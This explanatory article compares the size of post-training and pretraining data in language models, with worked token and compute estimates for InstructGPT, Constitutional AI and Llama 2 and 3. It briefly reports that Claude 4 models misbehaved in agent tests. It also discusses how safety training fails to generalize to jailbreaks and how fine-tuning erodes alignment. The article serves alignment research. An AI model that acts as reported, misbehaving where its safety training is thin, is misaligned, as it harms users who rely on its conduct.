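# The size of post-training data relative to pretraining data in large language models, 2020 to 2026

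## What are pretraining and post-training data, and why compare their sizes?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the text of an enormous corpus that includes web pages, computer code and reference works. Post-training is all the later training that turns this predictor into an assistant. It uses much less data, made up of example answers, judgments about which answers are better, and tasks that are scored. AI safety researchers are interested in the ratio between the two datasets because developers mostly use the smaller one when they deliberately shape a model's behavior, such as what it refuses to do and whether it admits ignorance.

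*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from the American chip maker NVIDIA, describes how an open model of the same name was trained, covering nearly every training stage in current use. Some of the clearest examples of post-training data come from an older model, InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT by further training GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text.

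### Pretraining and the base model

Language models process text that has first been cut into tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than an English word. The word "bear" is usually a single token, while "enthusiastically" may split into two or three. Developers also use tokens to report how much text a model has processed.

The exercise in pretraining is next-token prediction. After the words "The bear walked down to the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next ("beach", say) becomes a little more probable. This repeats at every position in every document. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity that training maximizes as

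$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{PT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $D_{\text{PT}}$ for the corpus, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself contains the right answer at each step, and so a pretraining corpus can be very large. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining ran to 20 trillion tokens.

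Each item in such a corpus is a document, such as a section of the California Code of Regulations. NVIDIA included this text along with filtered web pages, code, mathematics, academic papers and text in many languages. Part of the corpus is synthetic data, meaning text generated by another model. One batch consists of quiz questions based on encyclopedia articles, and some of the other synthetic data already imitates the format of post-training examples.

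Pretraining produces a base model. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes a base model as having "knowledge without behavior". Given a question, a base model may answer it or may add four more questions, because a page that opens with a question is often a quiz. Ouyang and colleagues explain that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

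### Mid-training

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training before post-training. It uses the same method as pretraining, next-token prediction on documents, but applies it to selected data. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, this was a "long-context phase", which prepared the model to work with very long inputs. A typical item in such a phase is an entire book or a large collection of program files. Mid-training can also include material about how a model should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used synthetic documents that discuss a model specification, a developer's written account of its model's intended behaviour. In one of their toy cases, an item would be an article explaining that the model favours certain cheeses because it values affordability.

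Researchers disagree about where mid-training belongs. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) treats it as a separate stage between pretraining and post-training, while *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) treats it as the second half of pretraining. The choice affects any ratio of the two because a mid-training set is small beside a pretraining corpus but can be several times larger than all the post-training data together, as it was for the experimental models trained from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). Counting mid-training data as post-training data would then multiply the post-training total while barely changing the pretraining total.

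### Post-training, one data item at a time

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Each item pairs a prompt with the response the model should give. One of the illustrative prompts from InstructGPT reads "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career"; the other half of the item is a list of five ideas that a contractor wrote out. InstructGPT's SFT set held about 13,000 such demonstrations. The mathematics hardly changes from pretraining, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* shows:

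$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and the average is over all such pairs in the SFT set. The model still predicts one token at a time, but $\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$ sums the log-probabilities of only the response's tokens. The prompt serves as context, and the model isn't trained to predict it.

A demonstration gives the model an example of a good answer. A preference comparison records only which of two responses to a prompt is better, so it carries less information than a demonstration, and it costs less to make. For example, a comparison might contain a request for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach, two drafts of the story, and a label marking the draft the judge preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several outputs at once, and each ranking breaks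 down into pairs. The judge can also be another language model, as *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* notes, in which case no person has to look at the item.

Developers use comparisons in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on them directly, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The older method first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons to predict what the judges would prefer. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, such as 1.7 for the bear story.

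That score makes reinforcement learning possible. The developer gives the assistant a prompt with no answer attached, the assistant generates a response, and the reward model or some other grader scores it. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. In symbols, it seeks to maximize

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

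where $r$ is the score. The important difference from SFT sits under the expectation sign: $y$ no longer comes from a data set, because the model produces it. Each such response, or sequence of actions, is a rollout. For a programming task, one rollout might be a transcript in which the model opens a file, changes a function, runs the tests and earns a score of 1 because they pass. What the developer supplies is the prompt and the means of scoring, so a short list of prompts can give rise to a great deal of text.

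Scoring methods vary widely. A reward model estimates which answers people would prefer, while a program can check the outcome in mathematics and code. For open-ended questions, developers may write a rubric. For example, one item in a data set that OpenAI made to train what it calls beneficial traits pairs an engineering conversation about charger firmware with a list of grading criteria, including "State the residual risk plainly." NVIDIA combined many kinds of task in a single round of reinforcement learning, covering reasoning, code, safety, chat and agent work (using software tools over many steps). According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who train mainly for reasoning and agent work often skip preference training and go directly from SFT to reinforcement learning with checkable outcomes.

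Nemotron 3 Ultra then went through distillation, in which one model learns from another. NVIDIA had trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models in parallel. The student, Nemotron 3 Ultra, generated rollouts (attempts at tasks), and the teachers provided guidance on every token. Each training item consists of one rollout and a teacher's probabilities for each token in it, which provide much more feedback than a single score at the end.

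Much post-training data teaches mathematics, programming or tool use, and safety examples made up a small fraction of both the SFT conversations and the preference pairs that Tice and colleagues used. A count of all post-training data therefore overstates the amount that teaches a model how to behave.

### The argument from data size

People compare the sizes of pretraining and post-training data because of an argument about generalization, which is how a model behaves in situations that its training did not contain. *Jailbroken* (2023) calls one version of this argument "mismatched generalization". It argues that because "pretraining is done on a larger and more diverse dataset than safety training", a model has many capabilities that its safety training never covered.

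A pretraining corpus that includes novels, court rulings, advice columns and quarrels contains a great deal about what people value, and a model has to learn some of it to predict the text. FAR AI's *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) offers some support. The paper found that the internal representations of a language model with no training for the task contained enough information about human wellbeing to do about as well on a test of moral judgment as an earlier model, BERT-large, did after training on the test's full training set.

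However, a model can know what people value without acting on it. The pretraining corpus also teaches it to continue a villain's speech as fluently as a nurse's. On this argument, the disposition to act well comes from post-training, which uses a limited number of examples, most of them resembling the chats or tasks the developer had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the model's competence may carry over because it rests on an immense variety of text, but its good conduct may not.

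Seth Herd's January 2026 essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the importance of variety with a network that learns to recognize forks. If the network has seen only forks with three to five tines, it will probably recognize a new one of similar design, but it may well fail on a two-tined wooden fork seen from below. Herd sees a similar leap in training a model as a chatbot and hoping that its conduct will extend to running the world, and warns that such misgeneralization "might be inevitable if the training set is narrow". Herd proposes adding a small proportion of much more varied examples, including high-stakes decisions about goals and human control, which need not make the data set much bigger.

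The second strand of the argument concerns weight. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, hold that a model tends to slide back towards its pretraining when it undergoes further fine-tuning, and they derive this from the sizes of the data sets. Their starting point is that prediction and compression are equivalent: a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They then consider a large pretraining set $D_1$, a small alignment set $D_2$ and an even smaller later set $D_3$ that disturbs the model. Writing $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for how poorly the model compresses the first two, they obtain

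$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1$$

As the disturbance grows, the fit to both data sets worsens, but the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of $k$ times faster. Ji and colleagues compare the data sets to two springs in series, where the larger data set is the stiffer spring and the same force stretches it much less than the soft one. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts this analogy and concludes that the pretraining distribution's "pull" on behaviour is orders of magnitude stronger than that of the alignment data.

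If the alignment set is all of the post-training data, $k$ is the inverse of the post-training share, which is post-training tokens divided by pretraining tokens. Under this theory, a tenfold rise in the share would make alignment about ten times less fragile relative to pretraining. But the derivation treats the model as if it had learned all the data sets together, with each one's influence measured by its size. Real training is sequential, with the alignment data near the end, and the formula doesn't account for the possibility that a token has more influence when it comes late.

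Two premises of the argument can be checked with numbers. The first is that the post-training set is much smaller than the pretraining set. Nobody disputes this for the early models, but the size of the gap today is less obvious, and raw figures are not enough to determine it. For example, InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations and Nemotron 3 Ultra's 20 trillion tokens come from different models four years apart, and the figures use different units, since a demonstration is a whole example and a token is a piece of a word.

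Token counts are less useful for testing the other premise, that smaller means weaker or narrower. A few thousand well-chosen examples can cover far more situations than a vast set of arithmetic problems. In May 2026 Anthropic attributed misconduct by its Claude 4 models in agent tests largely to narrow coverage in the training data. Nearly all the data that taught the models to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use, and outside that setting the model fell back on "its pretraining prior". More chat of the same kind would presumably not have helped.

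A small post-training set may still have a strong effect. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, post-training only has to select an existing character, which should take far less data than building one. That character would still have whatever traits pretraining had associated with it, and Tice and colleagues accordingly reject the assumption that pretraining produces a neutral model for later stages to shape. They suspect that tendencies learned from so large a share of the training may be hard to overwrite. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took the opposite view in 2025, calling pretraining a "minority influence" on a model's alignment and giving post-training much more weight.

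## How can a set of labels be compared with a corpus counted in tokens?

Comparing a set of labels with a corpus requires converting both to a common unit, because a label such as "response B is better" has no length and web text does not divide naturally into examples. The choice of unit can change the answer by a factor of several hundred. InstructGPT is a good worked example because Ouyang and colleagues published both the number and the average length of its prompts and demonstrations. They also kept GPT-3's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so tokens are counted the same way in both datasets.

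### Five units and one formula

Examples are the easiest unit to count. But an example can be a demonstration, a ranked prompt or a document, so counting examples gives a one-line answer the same weight as a whole book.

Unique tokens measure how much text a data set holds, counting each token once however often training uses it. Tokens processed include the repeats. If data set $j$ has $T_j$ unique tokens and training makes $e_j$ full passes over it (epochs), then

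$$T_{\text{processed}} = \sum_j e_j T_j$$

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, count SFT data by adding up the lengths of the examples and multiplying the total by the number of epochs.

A narrower count includes only the tokens that contribute to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Every token of a pretraining corpus contributes, but in SFT usually only the response tokens do. One reason to leave out the prompts, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a model trained to predict them may memorize them.

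Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, estimates it at six operations per parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, run the model forward to make a prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with $N$ parameters that processes $T$ tokens during training therefore needs about $6NT$ operations.

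The post-training share in any unit $u$ is

$$S_u = \frac{\text{amount of post-training data, in unit } u}{\text{amount of pretraining data, in unit } u}$$

and it means little unless the unit and the stage come with it. For SFT, the compute share ought to equal the share of tokens processed, since both stages train the same model and $6N$ cancels. Reinforcement learning breaks this equality because the model also has to generate the text it learns from, which makes each token more expensive.

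### GPT-3's 300 billion tokens

Brown and colleagues trained every version of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. That figure counts the tokens processed in training, while the corpus held about 499 billion. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 410 billion of the corpus. The rest came from two collections of books (67 billion in total), a smaller set of web pages (19 billion) and English Wikipedia (3 billion).

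Brown and colleagues sampled more often from the sources they thought were better, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only 44% of the Common Crawl text. Multiplying each source's size by the fraction used in training, and counting repeated text only once, gives about 238 billion distinct tokens.

GPT-3's pretraining set can therefore defensibly be put at 499, 300 or 238 billion tokens. These sizes differ by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the differences on the post-training side. The ratios below all use 300 billion, the figure people usually quote. Counting only unique tokens on both sides would make the post-training share about a quarter larger.

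Counting GPT-3's examples is less satisfactory. Brown and colleagues always trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and packed several short documents into one sequence where necessary, so 300 billion tokens come to about 146 million sequences. That is about 11,500 sequences for each of InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations. But this ratio compares a prompt and its answer, some 450 tokens together, with a block of text four or five times as long that may contain several unrelated documents.

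### The demonstrations

The prompts in InstructGPT's SFT training set averaged 408 tokens. The answers were much shorter. Contractors' responses to prompts that contractors had written averaged 38 tokens, and their responses to customers' prompts averaged 88. Since contractors wrote nearly nine-tenths of the prompts, the average demonstration comes to between 43 and 44 tokens. The set therefore held

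$$12{,}725 \times (408 + 43.6) \approx 5.7 \text{ million tokens}$$

or one token for every 52,000 in pretraining.

The true number of unique tokens is probably lower. Contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked cases, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by several tweets and their labels. OpenAI turned $K$ such cases into $K$ training examples, each with one case as the target and the other $K-1$ in the prompt, so every case appeared in all $K$ examples. OpenAI also filtered out prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, but the published lengths run up to 2,048, so the average may include prompts that were never used in training.

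The demonstrations alone total about 0.55 million tokens, roughly the length of four or five novels, or one token for every 540,000 in pretraining. Whether to use this figure or the 5.7 million depends partly on whether the prompts contributed to the loss, which Ouyang and colleagues do not specify.

Training usually excludes prompts from the loss, which may waste some of the data, because there is evidence that models can learn from predicting prompts. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict the instruction as well as the response. This helped most when the data set was small or when instructions were long and outputs short, as in InstructGPT's data, where prompts were more than nine times as long as demonstrations. On one such set of 13,533 examples, close to the size of InstructGPT's, the change raised a 7-billion-parameter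 model's win rate on a chat benchmark from 4.4% to 9.8%.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tested this more systematically by fine-tuning five base models on three data sets and varying the weights on prompt and response tokens between 0 and 1. The conventional setting, with zero weight on the prompt and full weight on the response, never produced the best average score. In many cases, training on prompts alone made the base model better at following instructions. It therefore seems fair to treat the response tokens as a lower bound on the number of tokens the model learns from, and all the tokens in the example as an upper bound. For InstructGPT, the upper bound is ten times the lower bound.

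Counting repetition widens the range again. OpenAI trained its SFT models on the demonstrations sixteen times, processing about 92 million tokens, or one for every 3,300 pretraining tokens. After the first pass, the models' loss on held-out demonstrations got worse, but further passes still improved their ratings from human judges. Even so, training on the same text sixteen times is hardly equivalent to training on sixteen times as much text.

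OpenAI used the sixteen-epoch models as a baseline. For the models that went on to reinforcement learning and became InstructGPT, it started again from GPT-3 and made two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. Leaving out that mixture, two passes make about 11.5 million tokens, so the ratio for InstructGPT is 1 to 26,000, rather than the baseline's 1 to 3,300.

### The comparisons

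For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses contains

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The whole set therefore yielded between 0.2 and 1.2 million pairs, before OpenAI dropped the ties.

The 33,207 rankings are a better measure of how much human judgment went into the model than the million comparisons derived from them, because many of those comparisons are redundant. When a contractor ranks nine responses, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training item.

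The token count for this set is partly a guess, because the published lengths cover prompts and demonstrations but not the ranked responses. The prompts averaged 199 tokens, for a total of 6.6 million. There were between 130,000 and 300,000 ranked responses. If they were about as long as the demonstrations for customers' prompts, the set held between 18 and 33 million tokens in total, three to six times as many as the SFT set.

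Adding those tokens to the SFT total would still be odd, because OpenAI used them to train a separate reward model with 6 billion parameters. The assistant learned from them only through that model's scores. None of the tokens was a prediction target either, because the reward model's loss depends on the difference between two scores. They can be counted as material OpenAI collected, but not as tokens the assistant processed in training.

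### Reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning set contained 31,144 customer prompts and no human labels. The prompts averaged 166 tokens, for a total of 5.2 million. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, each producing one new response, so every prompt was used about eight times.

The prompts across all these episodes total about 42 million tokens. OpenAI limited responses to 1,000 tokens, so the model generated at most 256 million more. Together, the prompts and responses came to no more than 300 million tokens, or one for every 1,000 tokens of pretraining. Each response received only a single score, so these tokens are not equivalent to the same amount of written text.

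InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage also used a great deal of pretraining text. Early runs had made the model worse at several public language benchmarks, including reading comprehension. To limit the damage, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model on GPT-3's original data alongside the rollouts, using eight pretraining examples for every episode, or about 2 million in total. If each example was a full sequence of 2,048 tokens, as in GPT-3's training, they contained 4.2 billion tokens, at least fourteen times as many as the rollouts. OpenAI also multiplied the pretraining part of each update by 27.8.

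Counting by stage would put all of this text in the post-training total, because it was used after pretraining ended, and the share would be about 1.5%. Without it, the rollouts come to at most 0.1%. The second figure is more useful because the extra text was included to preserve GPT-3's existing abilities and did not train it to act like an assistant.

### Compute

Ouyang and colleagues give compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Pretraining the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The sixteen-epoch SFT run took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and reinforcement learning with the pretraining mixture took 60, or 1.6%.

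OpenAI's compute figures do not match the token counts, although OpenAI reported them directly and they need no assumptions about length. At six operations per parameter per token, training on 92 million tokens should have taken about 1.1 petaflop/s-days. The reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days corresponds to about 400 million tokens.

Padding is the likely explanation. Developers often add blank tokens to short examples so that every item in a batch has the same length. If OpenAI padded each demonstration to 2,048 tokens, sixteen epochs would come to 417 million positions, very close to the number the compute implies. More than three-quarters of the SFT compute would then have gone to processing padding.

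The same assumption also accounts for the reported total of 60 petaflop/s-days. By the rule of six, 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining text would take 51 petaflop/s-days. For the rollouts, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts $2N$ operations for each token the model generates and $6N$ for each token it trains on, or $8N$ in all, while Shen and colleagues use about $10N$. At these rates, 256,000 episodes padded to 2,048 tokens would take between 8 and 11 petaflop/s-days, bringing the total to between 59 and 62.

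Ouyang and colleagues do not confirm either assumption, but the agreement is close enough to make both plausible. If both are right, about 85% of the compute in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage went to further training on GPT-3's pretraining corpus. The reinforcement learning itself would then have used about 0.25% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, and the widely available figure of 1.6% would overstate it by a factor of six.

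Compute has a more general weakness as a measure of data. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) splits the total into three parts:

$$F_{\text{total}} = F_{\text{rollout}} + F_{\text{update}} + F_{\text{reward}}$$

Here $F_{\text{rollout}}$ is the compute used to generate responses, $F_{\text{update}}$ the compute used to learn from them and $F_{\text{reward}}$ the compute used by the reward model. Only the update changes the assistant's parameters. If the developer trains once on every token generated, updates make up three-quarters of the assistant's own compute under the $2N$ and $6N$ rule. The fraction falls if the developer discards some rollouts without training on them. For a model that needs $R$ attempts to find one correct solution of $D$ tokens, *Reuse your FLOPs* gives the compute for finding it as $2RND$. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts therefore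 uses a hundred times as much compute to generate a correct solution as one that succeeds on its first attempt.

Post-training can also be compared with pretraining by counting updates to the model, each based on one batch of data. This method is rarely used, and it gives a very different result. GPT-3's batches grew to 3.2 million tokens, so its pretraining took only about 100,000 updates. InstructGPT's post-training used much smaller batches, with 8 demonstrations in each SFT batch and 64 episodes in each reinforcement learning batch. The two-epoch SFT run made a little over 3,000 updates and reinforcement learning made 4,000, so post-training had around 7% as many updates as pretraining. The post-training updates were probably smaller, since the peak learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was about 24 times lower in that SFT run than in pretraining. However,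 a token in a batch of 8 examples has far more influence on its update than a token in a batch of 3.2 million, and counts of tokens or operations don't reflect this difference.

### Which unit suits which question

The table sets out the main results for the demonstrations, with the reinforcement learning stage for comparison.

| Unit and stage | InstructGPT | GPT-3 pretraining | Ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
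| Response tokens, SFT | 0.55 million | 300 billion | 1 to 540,000 | 0.0002% |
| Unique tokens, SFT | 5.7 million | 300 billion | 1 to 52,000 | 0.002% |
| Tokens processed, SFT before reinforcement learning (2 epochs) | 11.5 million | 300 billion | 1 to 26,000 | 0.004% |
| Examples, SFT | 12,725 | 146 million sequences | 1 to 11,500 | 0.009% |
| Tokens processed, SFT baseline (16 epochs) | 92 million | 300 billion | 1 to 3,300 | 0.03% |
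| Compute, SFT baseline (petaflop/s-days) | 4.9 | 3,640 | 1 to 740 | 0.13% |
| Compute, reinforcement learning with pretraining text (petaflop/s-days) | 60 | 3,640 | 1 to 61 | 1.6% |

For the same 12,725 demonstrations, the ratio differs more than 700-fold between response tokens and compute. A writer can therefore use OpenAI's own numbers to make post-training look negligible, by quoting the first row, or substantial, by quoting the last.

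Unique tokens are a suitable measure when the concern is narrow training, because repeating an example does not show the model a new situation. The number of distinct prompts is also useful, since a million tokens could come from ten thousand short requests or a few hundred long ones.

Tokens processed are a better unit than unique tokens for the argument about weight, in which pretraining pulls the model back like a stiff spring. For InstructGPT's demonstrations, the ratio $k$ in that argument would be 52,000 by unique tokens and 26,000 by tokens processed, so switching to tokens processed halves the predicted fragility.

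The 0.55 million response tokens and the 33,207 rankings are the best measures of how much people specified about InstructGPT's behavior. Almost everything else in its post-training was prompts, the model's own output or text from the pretraining data.

Compute is the right unit for questions about budgets. Shen and colleagues trained small models to play chess and asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best fraction to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. They could not have found this by counting puzzles or tokens, because a token takes more compute in one stage than in the other.

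Unique tokens require the fewest assumptions when comparing models released years apart. Multiplying the number of examples by their average length gives an estimate. Estimating tokens processed also requires the number of epochs, and compute figures can include padding and recycled pretraining text that only a very detailed appendix would list.

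## How did the published data sets grow from 2022 to 2024?

Between 2022 and 2024, the largest published post-training sets grew from tens of thousands of examples to tens of millions. Comparison sets grew first because contractors can judge an answer faster than they can write one. SFT sets caught up once developers used models to write the examples. Pretraining corpora also grew, from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to 15 trillion or more, so the post-training share rose far less than the number of examples did. For Llama 2, the best-documented model of 2023, the SFT share probably fell.

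### Anthropic's sets of 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an assistant trained almost entirely on comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model that offered two responses at each turn. They chose the better response in the helpfulness task, while in the harmlessness task they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. A conversation usually contained about four comparisons, so the full set came from roughly 40,000 conversations.

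The labels were noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic accepted the noise in exchange for variety, hoping that many loosely checked conversations would be as useful as a smaller, carefully validated set.

Eight months later, Anthropic used a model to write the answers and many of the labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started from prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. A model trained only to be helpful answered these prompts, often harmfully. It then criticized its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote the answer. The model did this four times for each prompt.

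People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model generated another 140,335. Four revised answers to each prompt gave about 731,000 SFT examples. Two model answers to each of 135,296 human-written helpfulness prompts added 271,000. The total is almost exactly one million, nearly eighty times the size of InstructGPT's set, and no person wrote any of the answers. But many of the answers were close variants, because the million examples covered 318,000 prompts and the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

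Anthropic trained the reward model on 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by humans and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by a model. For harmlessness, humans contributed only the 42,496 prompts, two short lists of principles and a few worked examples. Crowdworkers still preferred the result to assistants that Anthropic had trained on human harmlessness labels. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because Anthropic had told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the older labels had rewarded evasion.

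### Llama 2's demonstrations

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta pretrained the model on 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times GPT-3's total, but collected only 27,540 demonstrations to turn it into a chat assistant. In one demonstration, an annotator wrote both a request for a poem about the first ten chemical elements and the poem itself.

Meta began SFT with public instruction data and could have used far more examples than it did, since millions were available from third parties. But many of these lacked diversity and quality, especially as examples of dialogue. Results improved notably when Meta set them aside and used fewer examples from its own vendors. An experiment called LIMA had just reached a similar conclusion about small, clean sets. The choice of vendor could also change the resulting model's performance markedly.

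Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and moved its effort to comparisons because writing more demonstrations no longer seemed the best use of annotators' time. Its researchers had examined 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find that the SFT model's answers were often competitive with the annotators'. A model learns little from demonstrations that are no better than its own answers, but annotators can still judge which of two decent answers is better.

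The length of the demonstrations is unpublished, so their token count has to be bounded. Meta trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. If no example exceeded one sequence, the set held at most

$$27{,}540 \times 4{,}096 \approx 113 \text{ million tokens}$$

or one for every 17,700 in pretraining. The real figure is probably much lower, because Meta joined examples end to end to fill the sequences, which would have been pointless if each one filled a sequence by itself. In Meta's comparison data, the average prompt had 31 tokens and the average response 234. If the demonstrations were similar, the whole SFT set came to about 7 million tokens, or one for every 270,000 in pretraining.

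Meta collected twice as many demonstrations for Llama 2 as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but they were probably a smaller share of the training text. InstructGPT's ratio was 1 to 52,000. To match it, Llama 2's demonstrations would have had to average about 1,400 tokens, and the two that Touvron and colleagues print are far shorter. Counting repeats would not raise Llama 2's relative share, since Meta made two passes over its demonstrations and OpenAI made between two and sixteen, depending on the model.

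The 27,540 examples include only Meta's own annotations, but the model card also lists public instruction sets among the fine-tuning data. If some of that public data remained in the final mix, the SFT total was larger than any of these estimates.

### Llama 2's comparisons

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons and combined them with public data sets, including Anthropic's and more than a million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, for a total of 2,919,326. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each on its own mixture of this data.

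The set grew so large partly because older comparisons went out of date as the assistant improved. Its answers came to differ from those the reward models had learned to judge, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on unfamiliar answers. Annotators delivered comparisons in weekly batches, and before each round of training Meta gathered new ones from the latest version of the assistant. More data also kept improving the reward models' accuracy, which had not levelled off by the end.

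To cover as many different prompts as possible, Meta asked annotators to choose between two responses rather than rank up to nine, as OpenAI had done. Its 1.4 million comparisons therefore contain much less of the redundancy that inflated InstructGPT's count. Many were still between responses of similar quality. On safety data, the safety reward model matched the annotators' choice 94% of the time when they had rated one response "significantly better", but only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure.

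Touvron and colleagues give an average of 798.5 tokens per example, where an example is one response together with the conversation before it. A comparison contains two such examples, and the reward models made a single pass over their data. One reading of Meta's set therefore took

$$1{,}418{,}091 \times 2 \times 798.5 \approx 2.26 \text{ billion tokens}$$

or about 0.11% of the pretraining total. This counts the shared conversation twice. Counting it once for each pair leaves about 1.46 billion tokens, of which 0.66 billion are the responses being compared. By the same method, Anthropic's helpful and harmless sets come to about 75 million tokens, a thirtieth of Meta's.

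Meta used the 2.26 billion tokens to train reward models, which it then used to train the assistant in two ways. For the first few versions, it used rejection sampling. The largest model generated several answers to a prompt, and Meta trained both that model and the smaller ones on the answer the reward model scored highest, as if it were a demonstration. For the last version, Meta added PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran it for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, or between 100,000 and 205,000 responses. At 234 tokens each, these would total at most 48 million tokens, about a fiftieth of the amount used to train the reward models.

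Only 18% of the safety comparisons paired a safe response with an unsafe one. Both responses were safe in 47% of them, and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta discarded the few cases in which annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining corpus, partly because it expected safety training to generalize better from fewer examples if the base model had seen such text. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic. If these were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, at least 35 times as many as all of Meta's demonstrations. Llama 2-Chat still compared well with other chat models in Meta's safety tests, which suggests that the number of tokens in a data set is a poor guide to its influence on the model.

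### What Meta disclosed about Llama 3

Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is nearly eight times the 2 trillion tokens Meta had reported for Llama 2. The 2024 paper puts Llama 2's corpus at 1.8 trillion tokens and does not explain the difference. The larger number may include repeated text, since Meta had sampled factual sources more often than others.

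Post-training ran in six rounds. In each, Meta collected new comparisons, produced new SFT data with the latest models, and trained first with SFT and then with direct preference optimization (DPO). Unlike Llama 2-Chat, the assistant therefore learned directly from the preference pairs. Meta still trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but mainly used the newest batches for DPO. It also dropped pairs whose responses annotators rated as similar, so it used fewer comparisons than it collected.

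*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives percentages and average lengths for these comparisons, but not their total number. General English made up 82% of the comparisons, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. An example, again one response with its preceding conversation, averaged 1,041.6 tokens, about 30% more than for Llama 2. The average response grew from 234 tokens to 284.

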